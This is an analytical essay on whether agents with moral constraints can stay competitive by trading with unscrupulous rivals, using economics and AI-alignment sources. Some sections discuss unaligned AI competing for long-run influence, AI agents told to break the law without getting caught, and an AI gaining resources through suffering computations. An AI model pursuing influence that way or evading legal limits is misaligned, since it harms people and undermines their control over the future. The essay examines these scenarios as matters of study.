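# Trading with Unscrupulous Agents: Competitiveness and Complicity

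## Scruples as a handicap, and the proposal to trade around it

Some agents refuse to do certain things even when they would benefit from doing them. A company may refuse to use forced labour, and a state may refuse to seize its neighbours' land. If such an agent competes with others that lack its scruples, it passes up opportunities that they take, and over time it may end up with a smaller share of whatever they are competing for. One possible remedy is for the agent to buy what its rivals produce by doing these things, without ever doing them itself. But the rivals set a price for what they sell, so trade may not close the gap. The buyer may also become complicit, that is, responsible for a wrong committed mainly by someone else, which would make the purpose of its refusal unclear.

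The agents can be people, firms, states or AI systems. Below, "the forbidden act" means exploitation, deception or appropriation (taking what belongs to others). A constrained agent follows a rule against the forbidden act, and its rivals do not. An unconstrained agent commits the act whenever it gains by doing so.

### Constraints and goals

Robert Nozick gave the standard account of such rules in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called them side constraints. A side constraint forbids an agent to do a certain kind of act, even when doing it once would prevent more acts of that kind. In Nozick's schema, the agent first rules out every available act that violates constraints C, then picks the remaining act that best serves its goal G. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the agent's goal is to minimize the weighted total of rights violations. Such an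 agent will violate someone's rights whenever doing so lowers the total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives an example in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B, who has done nothing to provoke it. If A's goal is to minimise killings, A kills B. If A is under a side constraint against killing, A leaves B alone, even though W then breaks the rule three times.

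Nozick justified this by arguing that people live separate lives. B gets nothing back for dying, so appealing to a greater overall good only hides the fact that A has used B to benefit others. He declined to settle whether the constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". This is a significant gap, because an agent that expects to lose everything to unscrupulous rivals could claim to be facing such a catastrophe.

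A side constraint might put an agent at a disadvantage because it rules out some options. One contributor to *What money pumps exist, if any, for deontologists?*, an online discussion of whether others can drain money from an agent that follows such rules, compared the agent to a pure utilitarian living in a world with fewer options. Removing options from a fixed list never makes the best available option better, and it leaves the agent with a worse one whenever the best option is among those removed.

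But a scruple can also give an agent new options. People like dealing with someone who never says what she doesn't believe, and the business this brings her may be worth more than what she could gain by lying. A scruple is a handicap only if she loses more by keeping it than she gains in business. That probably happens mostly where the people a violation would harm have nothing to offer as trading partners, or where nobody can tell which agents have the scruple.

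Competitiveness, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to keep one's share relative to rivals, so an agent can grow steadily richer and still not be competitive. Suppose two agents start with equal holdings, and one grows by 5% a year while the other, because of its scruples, grows by 4% (the figures are invented). After a century the scrupulous agent is about fifty times richer than when it started, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about 28%. The smaller share doesn't matter if the agent wanted wealth to feed its members. But if it wanted influence over something the two must divide, such as a finite stock of land or the outcome of a war, it has lost nearly half of the influence it had.

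### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry is stated most sharply in writing about advanced AI, as an exception to a more optimistic idea called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose that an extra move never hurts in some game, and that the second player has a winning strategy. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be the second player, and follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Despite the name, the first player takes nothing from the second, and only has access to any strategy the second could have used.

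In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition for influence over the future. His strategy-stealing assumption concerns unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It holds that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it is useful for many different ends, as money and knowledge are. Put generally, the assumption is that agents with different values can use any strategy for gaining long-run influence equally well.

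If that is true, a reassuring argument follows, which Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99% and are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Each group can do whatever the AI does, so by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together should expect to keep 99% of the total. Their values differ from the AI's, but the difference affects only what each party finally does with what it has won.

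Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument and listed ways it could fail. The eleventh is that people care about how they acquire resources as well as what they do with them, so agents without such scruples could pull ahead unless a majority stops them.

This differs from most of the other ways the assumption could fail, which involve a lack of ability. For instance, a group may be unable to understand a rival's plan, or unable to get its own AI systems to pursue an equally good one. Better technology might fix those problems. A constrained agent may find and understand the winning strategy, but it still won't carry it out. Making the agent smarter helps only if it finds an equally good strategy that breaks no rule.

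Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on decision theory, suggested in a comment on Christiano's list that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve large-scale suffering, for example by running many computer processes that can suffer. Humans who care about suffering would then have to match it or fall behind. Dai added that an AI might choose such a method precisely because others would not copy it. Christiano replied that it was unclear to him whether this was possible, and stressed that he had never imagined one side literally watching and copying the other.

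Dai's second suggestion seems to need special conditions. A rival that picks a repugnant method over a more productive clean one makes itself poorer, which makes sense only if it cares more about its lead than about its total, as it might well in a contest for shares. Such a rival would also be reluctant to sell the product, since selling it would give away the advantage it had made itself poorer to gain.

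The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the subject in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco on whether good values can compete successfully. He listed deontological constraints (another name for side constraints) among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail, since an AI that cares only about making paperclips may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent is not. He listed separately the case in which the most competitive strategy is directly bad by the good agent's values, for example because it involves exploitation or tyranny. Either problem can occur without the other. An agent might refuse to tell a lie it thinks is harmless, or it might hate the results of a practice it has no rule against.

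Carlsmith also distinguished all such failures from arms races and similar traps. In an arms race, every party would prefer that all of them spent less, so all have a reason to sign an agreement. An agent that gains from stealing has no comparable reason to agree to a ban on theft. He conceded that the problem is set up a little unfairly, since whoever poses it chooses the rival. If the rival has constraints of its own, the asymmetry disappears. So a scruple is a handicap relative to particular competitors, and how much to worry depends on whether competitors without it exist and can grow.

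If scruples are a handicap, the usual answer is to restrain the competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that could each in principle do this: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so strong that communities can ignore what their neighbours do. He uses the spread of farming to show what happens without them. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though probably few would have chosen that outcome if they had been able to.

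Competitive disadvantages seem easier to survive today. Assadi notes that many practices which seem to be competitive disadvantages are widespread and durable, and he gives the heavy regulation of nuclear power as a possible example. But he also gives reasons to think this may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for economically inefficient choices, and technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate the less efficient institutions at any one level of it, but neither condition has to last. It seems that a scruple can survive for a long time despite being a disadvantage, but nobody should count on it surviving indefinitely.

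World governments and universal agreements are hard to achieve. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, but he acknowledged how frightening the necessary controls could be. Trade is attractive by comparison because it needs only a willing buyer, a willing seller and a price.

### Buying instead of doing

The outsourcing proposal starts from the wording of the constraint. A side constraint forbids the agent to do the act itself, and buying something is on the face of it a different act. So the constrained agent can do work its rules allow, sell the results, and use the proceeds to buy what its rivals make by doing the forbidden act. Economists would expect both sides to gain from the exchange. *What money pumps exist, if any, for deontologists?* gives an innocent example, in which someone with a rule against hauling water is more likely than other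 people to pay for water delivery. She spends money that they would save, but nobody has swindled her, since, given her rule, she is better off with the service than without it.

The proposal also has some moral support, at least on one understanding of constraints. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses "quiet deontology", a view on which moral rules govern only an agent's own actions, so she is not guilty of other people's breaches. A quiet deontologist need not stop a rival from doing what she may not do herself. The view does not obviously settle whether she may pay for it, because paying is one of her own actions.

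The proposal's plausibility depends a good deal on what the buyer does. Outsourcing can take four forms, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose an agent will not drive people off their land, and a rival does so to cut the timber.

The agent might order the act by hiring the rival to clear a particular valley and deliver the wood, in which case the eviction happens because of the request. Or it might buy the product regularly, taking a shipload of timber every month without asking which valley it came from. It has not requested any eviction, but the rival plans next year's clearances expecting the agent to keep buying. Or it might buy only stock that already exists, such as the contents of a warehouse whose owner has given up the business. This purchase cannot have caused the evictions, which are already over, but a buyer who does this often enough will encourage other sellers to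 fill warehouses. Or the agent might benefit without paying, as when it uses a road that the rival built to carry the logs, and the rival receives nothing and may not know.

As a rough rule, the more useful a form of trade is to the buyer, the more closely it ties the buyer to the act. An order gets the agent the timber it wants when it wants it, but old stock runs out, and a rival can close its own road.

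An agent that objects to such trades can widen its constraint to forbid paying others to do the act. It then loses whatever trade would have recovered, and it must define what counts as paying. A rule against only direct payment for an eviction encourages the use of intermediaries, and companies will appear whose methods nobody can inspect. A rule against every act that might eventually lead to an eviction would leave the agent unable to do anything, because in a large and uncertain world any act might. As a compromise, the agent might avoid only acts that it knows have more than some small chance of causing an eviction, but a blackmailer can then threaten to arrange evictions that follow from whatever the agent does next.

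Outsourcing differs from the exchange Ord describes in *Moral Trade*, which leaves each side thinking its own moral view is better satisfied. A constrained agent making that kind of trade might pay its rival to leave the valley alone, whereas an agent that outsources pays for the timber.

No published work appears to set out the outsourcing proposal in full as a reply to the worry about scruples. One has to assemble it from the theory of trade and the ethics of complicity. The resulting proposal faces two tests.

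The first question is whether trade restores competitiveness. To be competitive, the buyer has to keep its share against the rivals it is paying. Ending up richer than it would have been without trading is not enough, since almost any voluntary exchange achieves that.

The second question is whether the constraint still serves its purpose. A purchase may be compatible with that purpose if it was to keep the agent from doing wrong itself, but if it was to let people stay on their land, ordering timber every month looks very much like abandoning it.

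## Economic theory: how much of the handicap trade removes

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that buying from a rival will help. Two parties gain from specialising and exchanging whenever their relative costs differ, even if one of them makes everything more cheaply. David Ricardo illustrated this in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) with two countries and two goods. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the cloth takes 90 men and the wine 80, so Portugal needs less labour for both. But if England trades the cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90.

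A scruple can put an agent in England's position in Ricardo's example. A mine owner who refuses to use forced labour can still mine ore, but it costs him more, while his cost of growing wheat is unchanged. So he should grow wheat and buy ore. Comparative advantage guarantees that he will be no poorer than if he had produced both himself, but he may still fall behind the people he buys from.

### Food, ore and machines

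An invented example shows the difference between the two. A constrained agent and an unconstrained agent can each work 100 hours. Either can produce a unit of food in one hour. A unit of ore takes the unconstrained agent one hour and the constrained agent two, because the faster method involves the forbidden act. A machine requires one unit of food and one of ore, and each agent wants as many machines as possible.

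Without trade, the constrained agent spends three hours on each machine and builds 33.3 of them. Its rival spends two hours on each and builds 50. The constrained agent therefore has 40% of the total.

Now the two agents can trade, and a unit of ore costs p units of food. The constrained agent will not pay more than 2, since it can dig a unit of ore in the time it takes to grow 2 units of food. The rival will not accept less than 1, since it could grow a unit of food in the hour it takes to dig a unit of ore. At any price in between, the constrained agent does best to grow only food. It harvests 100 units, and each machine costs it 1 + p units, so it builds 100/(1 + p) machines. The rival spends all its time digging and produces 100 units of ore. Together they have enough food and ore for 100 machines, so the constrained agent's share is 1/(1 + p).

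| | Constrained agent's machines | Rival's machines | Constrained agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 33.3 | 50 | 40% |
| Ore costs 1 unit of food | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Ore costs 1.5 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Ore costs 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3% |

Trade never makes the constrained agent poorer, but it raises the agent's share only if ore costs less than 1.5. At a price of 1.75, the agent builds 36.4 machines, about 9% more than it could alone, but its share falls from 40% to 36.4%.

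Suppose these two agents are the only ones in the world, and each cares only about its share. A price below 1.5 lowers the seller's share and a price above 1.5 lowers the buyer's, so no price benefits both. They would probably not trade, even though trading would let them build 100 machines in total instead of 83.3. The outsourcing proposal therefore requires either sellers who care more about their wealth than their share, or several sellers who each expect another to make the sale if they hold out.

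### What sets the price

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, worked out where a price of this kind will settle. In his main example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany. The cloth must then exchange for between 15 and 20 yards of linen. At 15 Germany gets the whole benefit of the trade, and at 20 England does. Between those limits, the price moves until the goods each country wants from the other are equal in value. The country that wants little from abroad, and whose goods are in great demand there, gets the better terms.

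If each agent in the food and ore example is replaced by a group of many producers who compete with one another, the price depends on the relative size of the two groups.

If the constrained group is the smaller one, say with 60 hours against 140, its rivals have more hours than they need to dig everyone's ore, so some of them must grow food. A farmer produces one unit of food an hour. If a unit of ore sold for more than one unit of food, farmers would switch to digging until the price fell back to one. At that price, the constrained group builds 30 machines and its rivals build 70, in proportion to their hours, so trade removes the whole handicap.

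If the constrained group is larger, with 140 hours to its rivals' 60, the rivals cannot dig enough ore for everyone even if they do nothing else. Some constrained producers have to dig their own at two hours a unit, and the others bid up the rivals' ore until its price is also two hours of work a unit. At that price the constrained group builds 46.7 machines, the same as without trade, while its rivals build 40 instead of 30. Trade therefore lowers the constrained group's share of machines from 61% to 54%.

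When the groups are exactly equal, any price from 1 to 2 will balance the market. The price jumps at that point because of the assumption that machines need food and ore in fixed proportions. Mill also considered people who spend the same amount on a good whatever it costs. If both groups spent half their income on ore and half on food, the price would rise gradually with the constrained group's relative size. It would be 1.5 when that group was one and a half times as large as its rivals, and would reach 2 when it was twice as large. Mill concluded that, other things equal, the richest countries gain least from a given amount of foreign trade.

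So the proposal works best when a small scrupulous minority buys from a large, competitive and unscrupulous population. This is roughly the opposite of the case that prompted the strategy-stealing assumption, in which humans start with nearly everything.

The size of the handicap doesn't matter for that minority. Suppose the rivals find an even quicker way of doing the forbidden act, so that ore takes them half an hour instead of an hour. Without trade, they would now build twice as many machines per hour as the constrained group. With trade and competing sellers, the price of ore falls to half a unit of food, and both groups build 66.7 machines per 100 hours, as if the constrained group could use its rivals' method itself. The constrained group can also now account for up to two thirds of all hours, rather than half, before it stops getting this price, because fewer diggers can supply everyone.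 In this simple economy, a constrained group can match its rivals' output per hour as long as its share of all hours is no larger than the share of all work that its rules allow.

The constrained group's own clean method matters even if nobody uses it, because it limits the price rivals can charge. If the method took 1.5 hours instead of 2, a constrained majority would pay less for every unit it bought. Without a clean method, there would be no limit on what the rivals could charge a constrained group larger than their own.

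A cartel is the obvious danger for a small buyer. If the rivals agree not to undercut one another, they can keep the price just below 2 whatever the size of the two groups. The group with 60 hours would then build about 20 machines instead of 30, and its share would fall to about 20%, slightly below the 22% it would have without trade. But each member of the cartel could sell more by charging a little less. Buyers can also combine. If the group with 140 hours bought through a single agency that refused to pay more than 1, it would build 56.7 machines instead of 46.7 and have 65% of the total.

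Moving the goods also uses resources. If delivering each unit of ore took half a unit of food, and the buyer supplied that food, then with two equal groups trading at a price of 1, the constrained group would build 40 machines and the other group 50, giving the constrained group 44% of the total. Resources used to disguise where goods came from would have the same effect.

Some historical evidence suggests that competition among sellers can pass the gains from a forbidden act on to people who never commit it. Thomas and Bean (1974), in *The Fishers of Men*, asked who got the difference between what enslaved people produced in Britain's American colonies and what their owners spent on keeping them alive. Plantation owners were numerous (Jamaica alone had 651 sugar plantations by 1786) and bid against each other for labour, which drove up the price of slaves until planting paid no more than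 other businesses. Merchants and shippers also competed away their profits, so the surplus passed back to the captors in Africa. But anyone could take up capturing people, and Thomas and Bean compared this to an ocean fishery with too many boats, where the extra effort uses up most of the profit. The excess captures also made slaves, and hence plantation crops, cheaper than they would otherwise have been. Thomas and Bean concluded that the only clear gainers were the Europeans who bought sugar, tobacco and other plantation crops.

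British buyers gained little. Even on the deliberately absurd assumption that sugar and tobacco sold at half the price they should have, buyers saved only 2 to 3% of national spending. Thomas and Bean inferred the absence of profits mainly from how the markets worked, with little direct evidence of what traders earned, and they admitted that their evidence on how captors in the African interior operated was weak. *Private Tooth Decay as Public Economic Virtue* (2016), a later article on the sugar trade, describes their conclusion as a radical departure from earlier economic assessments. If they were right, the price was close to the sellers' costs, and a buyer with scruples about slavery would have paid the same price as the many buyers who had none.

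### What happens as both sides grow

Machines increase later output, so a small difference in output can compound. Suppose each machine built in a year adds 0.06 hours to its owner's capacity from then on. Without trade, the constrained group then grows by 2% a year and its rivals by 3%, so the constrained group's share falls towards zero however large it was at first.

If the constrained group starts with 80% of all hours, trade at first makes its share fall faster. Because the group is the larger side, it pays 2 for its ore and still grows by 2% a year, while its rivals' growth rises to 4%. After about 71 years its share is down to half, when without trade it would still have been 67%. The two sides are then equal, ore becomes plentiful, and the price falls to 1. From that point both grow by 3% a year and the share stays at about half. Without trade, the share would have reached half after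 about 142 years and kept falling, to 18% after 300 years and 3% after 500.

This depends on growth being gradual. If capacity grew in large jumps, the constrained group's share could drop well below half before the price adjusted, and nothing would bring it back up. A group that starts below half keeps the share it has.

In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) find something similar in a much richer model, where countries differ in technology, patience and economic policy. Without trade, the countries grow at permanently different rates. If each specialises in its own products and they trade even a little, they all end up with the same long-run growth rate, and their differences lead to stable differences in relative income. This happens because a country that accumulates capital faster than average puts more of its products on the world market. Their price falls,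 which makes further investment there less rewarding, while demand for other countries' products rises. A scruple that makes investment more expensive would act much like a bad policy in this model, leaving a country relatively poor without making it fall further and further behind.

Acemoglu and Ventura also estimated the effect from data on growth across countries. They found that growing one percentage point faster through accumulation goes with a fall of about 0.6 points in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. The effect is sizeable, but it requires specialisation. If buyers regard foreign and domestic products as interchangeable, a country can expand without lowering its prices, so this effect does not slow its growth. The historical record is also mixed. Relative incomes were fairly stable between 1960 and 1990, but the gaps between countries seem to have widened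 a good deal in the previous century.

Ricardo pointed to another condition, that capital stays where it is. England could keep exchanging the work of 100 men for the work of 80 only because English owners of capital were reluctant to send it to Portugal, and he acknowledged that they would profit if wine and cloth were both made there. In the food and ore example, when the price of ore is 2, an hour's work earns the rivals twice as much food as it earns the constrained group. An investor without scruples would move money to the rivals, and a constrained majority would shrink even faster. At a price of 1, the returns are equal, so mobile capital does not threaten a small constrained group.

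### Which forbidden acts yield something to buy

All of this assumes that the forbidden act yields a product and that somebody is willing to sell it. Both conditions often hold for exploitation, less often for deception, and only with some qualifications for appropriation.

Exploitation comes closest to the ore example. Forced labour produces sugar, cotton or metal that is physically the same as anyone else's, and a buyer can use it without having been where it was produced. If an AI system gained its resources by running computer processes that suffer, as Wei Dai imagined, it could presumably sell the results too.

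But an exploiter keeps some of what it gains, such as the skills its people learn from running mines for decades. Competition passes any savings on ore to the buyer through the price, but if those skills also help with other things, such as building tunnels or organising an army, the buyer gets none of that benefit unless the miners sell their expertise separately. Economists have studied the general problem of learning by doing, in which trade changes what a country makes and therefore what it gets better at. A constrained agent that gives up mining may also lose the ability to mine at its old cost, which raises the most its suppliers can charge.

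Deception often produces nothing that an honest agent could buy. A lie usually transfers something from the person deceived to the liar. If it transfers money, trade doesn't help, because nobody will sell a hundred pounds for ninety. If the liar wins a contract by making false claims about its product, the loser may well be the honest competitor, who would have to pay the liar roughly what the contract is worth to get it back. Some deceptions do produce something others can use, such as a secret that a spy learned under a false name, or medical records that patients handed over after someone misled them about how the records would be used. An honest company could also hire another firm to mislead its customers, but then it would be ordering the deception.

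Appropriation yields things that are easy to sell, such as land, timber and stolen designs. But seizing a field doesn't add to the supply of fields, so a rival that seizes one worth 100 at a cost of 10 has no reason to sell it for much less than 100, unless it can easily seize another. If many fields are left and many people are seizing them, competition may bring the price down, as it does with ore. But those people also compete to reach each field first, and Thomas and Bean's comparison with overfishing then applies. More people join in until seizing land pays no better than honest work. The unscrupulous then have no advantage from seizing land, and the constrained agent's handicap is smaller than it seemed.

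The constrained agent may still have to defend its own fields. Thomas and Bean thought that the slave trade led Africans to put much of their resources into defence and to avoid owning wealth that was hard to protect. Counting these costs, they judged that the trade almost certainly left even the Africans who remained in Africa worse off on the whole. A constrained agent that is itself the victim of theft or fraud has nothing to gain as a customer and needs protection instead.

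Military strength is harder to buy from a rival. If two states are enemies and each values weapons only for the lead they give, the seller loses as much advantage as the buyer gains, so the buyer would never offer enough to make up for the loss. The same is true of anything else that matters only relative to a rival. A third party may be willing to sell, because a state that competes with neither side, or competes with the constrained agent's rival, loses little by arming the constrained agent.

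Trade therefore seems most useful when the forbidden act lowers the cost of an ordinary commodity that many people sell. It is least useful in the contests that worry people most, where one side wants to defeat the other and could do so by force or fraud.

### Refusing to deal

A constrained agent could refuse to deal with anyone who lacks its scruples, rather than outsource to them. Recent work on AI formalizes this option in response to an argument that competition will eliminate constraints.

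The argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He notes that natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals vary, generations resemble each other to some extent, and traits affect how widely an individual spreads. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since companies will want different systems, build new ones out of old ones, and copy whatever works. Hendrycks imagines most companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. He expects agents with weaker side constraints to do better in general "because they have more options". An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but it will have an advantage when breaking the law is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the broader claim that natural selection often favours selfish characteristics,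 meaning those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans.

An agent with more options does at least as well as one with fewer if other people behave the same way toward both. But people often behave differently, as when an honest person gets business because others trust her word. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models how a constraint can be valuable because it rules things out, and yet eventually disappear.

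The model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people meet at random and each either cooperates or defects. In Ao and Wu's example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always prefer to defect. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator, which is worth 6 to them, than exploit one for 5, but they still don't want to be exploited. Nobody can see another person's type.

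Without AI, a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other person will. If fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

Each person now chooses an AI agent to act for her, and the other person sees which one she chose. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Selfish people never choose the moral AI. A conditional cooperator might, because choosing it proves that she will cooperate, and another conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will then cooperate in return. Some conditional cooperators find this worth the risk of meeting a defector if more than a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators. In general, the cutoff is (P − S)/(R + b − S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual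 defection, S is the payoff from cooperating with a defector, and b is the extra value that conditional cooperators put on mutual cooperation.

Selfish people can see the moral AI too, and they defect against its users. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators and the payoffs are the same, the model implies that 70% of them adopt the moral AI. The material payoff of conditional cooperators then averages about 1.3, up from 1 when everybody defected, while selfish people average about 2.1. So the cooperators become richer but less competitive, like a buyer who pays 1.75 for ore.

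Ao and Wu assume that over a longer period, the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline. When they fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses the moral AI any more, everyone defects, and selection stops. Ao and Wu call the moral AI self-liquidating because its success makes the people who want it rarer. Their conclusion resembles Hendrycks's, but the reason is almost the reverse, since people want the moral AI only because it is constrained.

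Imperfections change where the decline in conditional cooperators stops. If people can identify each other's AI only half of the time, the moral AI is less useful and people give it up sooner, which leaves conditional cooperators at a third of the population instead of a sixth. If the constraint fails 10% of the time and lets its user defect, the moral AI becomes slightly more attractive, so people keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5% of the population.

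The outcome changes if people can refuse to interact after seeing the other person's AI. If either refuses, each gets a fallback payoff lower than the 3 they would get by cooperating. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone), everybody uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because they can't find partners without it. Everyone gets 3, and the share of cooperators stops falling.

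But this is only one of the possible equilibria. The selfish still come out ahead in others, and the cooperators do not come out ahead in any. If the fallback payoff is 0.5, some equilibria favour the selfish even when conditional cooperators are only a twelfth of the population, well below the share at which the decline would otherwise have stopped. The right to refuse makes a good outcome possible, but we cannot predict from the model whether people will reach it.

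How much weight this deserves depends mainly on whether human preferences follow material payoffs. People do imitate the successful, but they also get their values from parents and religions, and a trait that disadvantages its holders may persist for a long time. The model also leaves out reputation and matches people at random, whereas Ao and Wu cite work in which cooperators do better because they meet each other more often than they would by chance. If preferences do roughly follow payoffs, though, the damage could outlast the competition that caused it. Assadi makes the general point that competition can change what agents value, so even if someone later ends it, whoever then chooses the future will do so with altered values.

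Outsourcing could not have helped the cooperators in this model, because the forbidden act is defection, which harms the moral AI's own users and produces nothing they could buy. Their natural defence is to refuse to deal with defectors. Refusing can also give selfish agents a reason to accept the constraint, whereas buying ore does not give rivals an incentive to change how they mine.

When there is a product to trade, the effect of refusing to buy it depends on the group's size. In the earlier example, the constrained group has 60 hours and its rivals have 140. If the group refuses to buy their ore, it builds 20 machines instead of 30, while the rivals still build 70, because they were earning no more from digging than they could from farming. If the group has the 140 hours and its rivals the 60, it builds 46.7 machines whether it trades or not, and refusing cuts its rivals' output from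 40 machines to 30. So a group that cares about its share should buy if it is small, and refuse or bargain as a single buyer if it is large. A large group would have trouble sticking to either policy, because any seller could tempt its members one at a time with a price slightly below 2.

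## Economic theory: how much wrongdoing a purchase causes

When the small group in the ore example refused to trade, it ended up with fewer machines, but it also reduced forbidden digging. The rivals dug all 100 units of ore in that economy by the forbidden method with trade, but only 70 without it. The 30-unit drop was exactly the amount the group had been buying.

When one buyer buys one unit less, total production usually falls by less than one unit, because the price tends to fall and other people buy some of what she has left. Below, pass-through means the fall in total production for each unit she doesn't buy. It is 1 if production falls by the whole unit and 0 if other buyers take all of it.

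### Supply, demand and pass-through

Pass-through depends on how strongly sellers and other buyers respond to the price. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers then cut their purchases. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but here it is positive.)

Suppose, using invented figures, that miners sell a million tonnes of ore a year at £100 a tonne, with a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.5. A buyer of 10,000 tonnes a year, 1% of the total, stops buying. Each 1% fall in price cuts production by 1.5% and raises other buyers' purchases by about 0.5%, which together would close a gap of 2%. Closing the 1% gap therefore takes a price fall of only 0.5%, to £99.50. Production drops by 7,500 tonnes and other buyers take the remaining 2,500,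 so pass-through is 0.75.

The general formula follows from the fact that purchases must equal sales. Let c be the amount one buyer takes, D(p) the amount everyone else takes at price p, and S(p) the amount sellers produce, so that c + D(p) = S(p). If c falls by one unit, the price falls by 1/(S′ − D′), where S′ and D′ are the slopes of the two curves and D′ is negative. Production falls by S′ times that amount, which is S′/(S′ − D′). For a buyer who is a tiny part of the market, this is the same as:

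pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

*Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that a tiny buyer's effect on other people does not vanish in a large market. If the market becomes a thousand times larger, her effect on the price becomes a thousand times smaller, but a thousand times as many people respond to it.

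If supply is fixed, pass-through is zero. In the example of the timber warehouse whose owner has given up the business, someone else buys whatever one buyer leaves, at a lower price. A buyer who accepts only stock made before a cut-off date relies on the same reasoning. A binding legal limit on output has a similar effect, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that buying less can still reduce production by foreign suppliers the limit doesn't cover.

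If sellers can produce any amount at the same cost per unit, supply is perfectly elastic and pass-through is 1. When one buyer stops buying, the price doesn't fall, so nobody else has a reason to buy more. The small group's ore market worked like this because its rivals could always switch between farming and digging at the same rate, which was also why the group got its ore so cheaply. In this example, at least, outsourcing best restores competitiveness under the same conditions that make every unit bought add a full unit of wrongdoing.

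People often defend a purchase as permissible because somebody else would have bought the goods anyway (the replacement argument). When pass-through is 0.75, other people would have bought only a quarter of those goods.

When pass-through is low, a purchase causes less wrongdoing but may enrich the wrongdoers more, which is a drawback for a buyer who competes with them. The buyer of 10,000 tonnes spends about £1 million a year. Her purchases keep the price 50p higher on every tonne that anyone buys, which gives the miners about £500,000 in extra profit. If supply were fixed, her purchases would cause no extra mining, but they would raise the price by about 2% and the miners' profits by about £2 million, mostly at other buyers' expense.

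### Estimates for meat, milk and eggs

Some of the most useful estimates come from farming, because people who object to how farmers treat animals want to know what giving up meat achieves. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk calculated pass-through for several products. Tomasik (2009) copied their figures from a draft in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*. When someone gives up a pound of milk, total consumption falls by 0.56 pounds. The fall is 0.68 pounds for beef, 0.69 for veal, 0.74 for pork and 0.76 for chicken. Giving up one egg reduces total consumption by 0.91 eggs. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite the same figure for chicken from the published book. The other five figures come only from Tomasik's copy, and he warned that the book might differ from the draft.

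These figures probably understate the effect over several years. Cattle farmers are slow to respond because a calf takes most of a year to be born and much longer to raise. Given time, they can sell land or switch to other work. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, argue that in a competitive industry the cost of production determines the long-run price, so a fall in demand cannot keep the price down and lead other people to buy more. They conclude that pass-through for chicken is close to 1 over perhaps six months to a year. But they acknowledge that long-run supply elasticities are hard to measure and good estimates for particular industries are lacking. Supply that depends on something scarce, such as good land or a rich seam of ore, will probably remain less responsive.

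The pass-through for ore mined with forced labour could be well outside the range for meat. It would depend largely on how easily mine owners can find more people to coerce, and on what they would do with the people they already hold if sales fell.

### Reshuffling

A buyer may look for a clean supplier, one that makes the same product without committing the forbidden act. This can fail because of reshuffling, in which clean output goes to scrupulous buyers and tainted output goes to everyone else.

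Suppose mines produce 40 tonnes of clean ore and 60 of tainted ore, and nobody can tell the two apart once they are in use. Scrupulous buyers take 30 tonnes. If they choose at random, they get about 12 clean tonnes and 18 tainted ones. If they insist on clean ore, they take 30 of the 40 clean tonnes, and everyone else takes the other 10 and all 60 tainted tonnes. The scrupulous buyers have stopped using tainted ore, but no mine has changed its methods. If these buyers wanted 50 tonnes of clean ore, they would have to outbid one another for it, and the higher price would give some mine owners a reason to change their methods.

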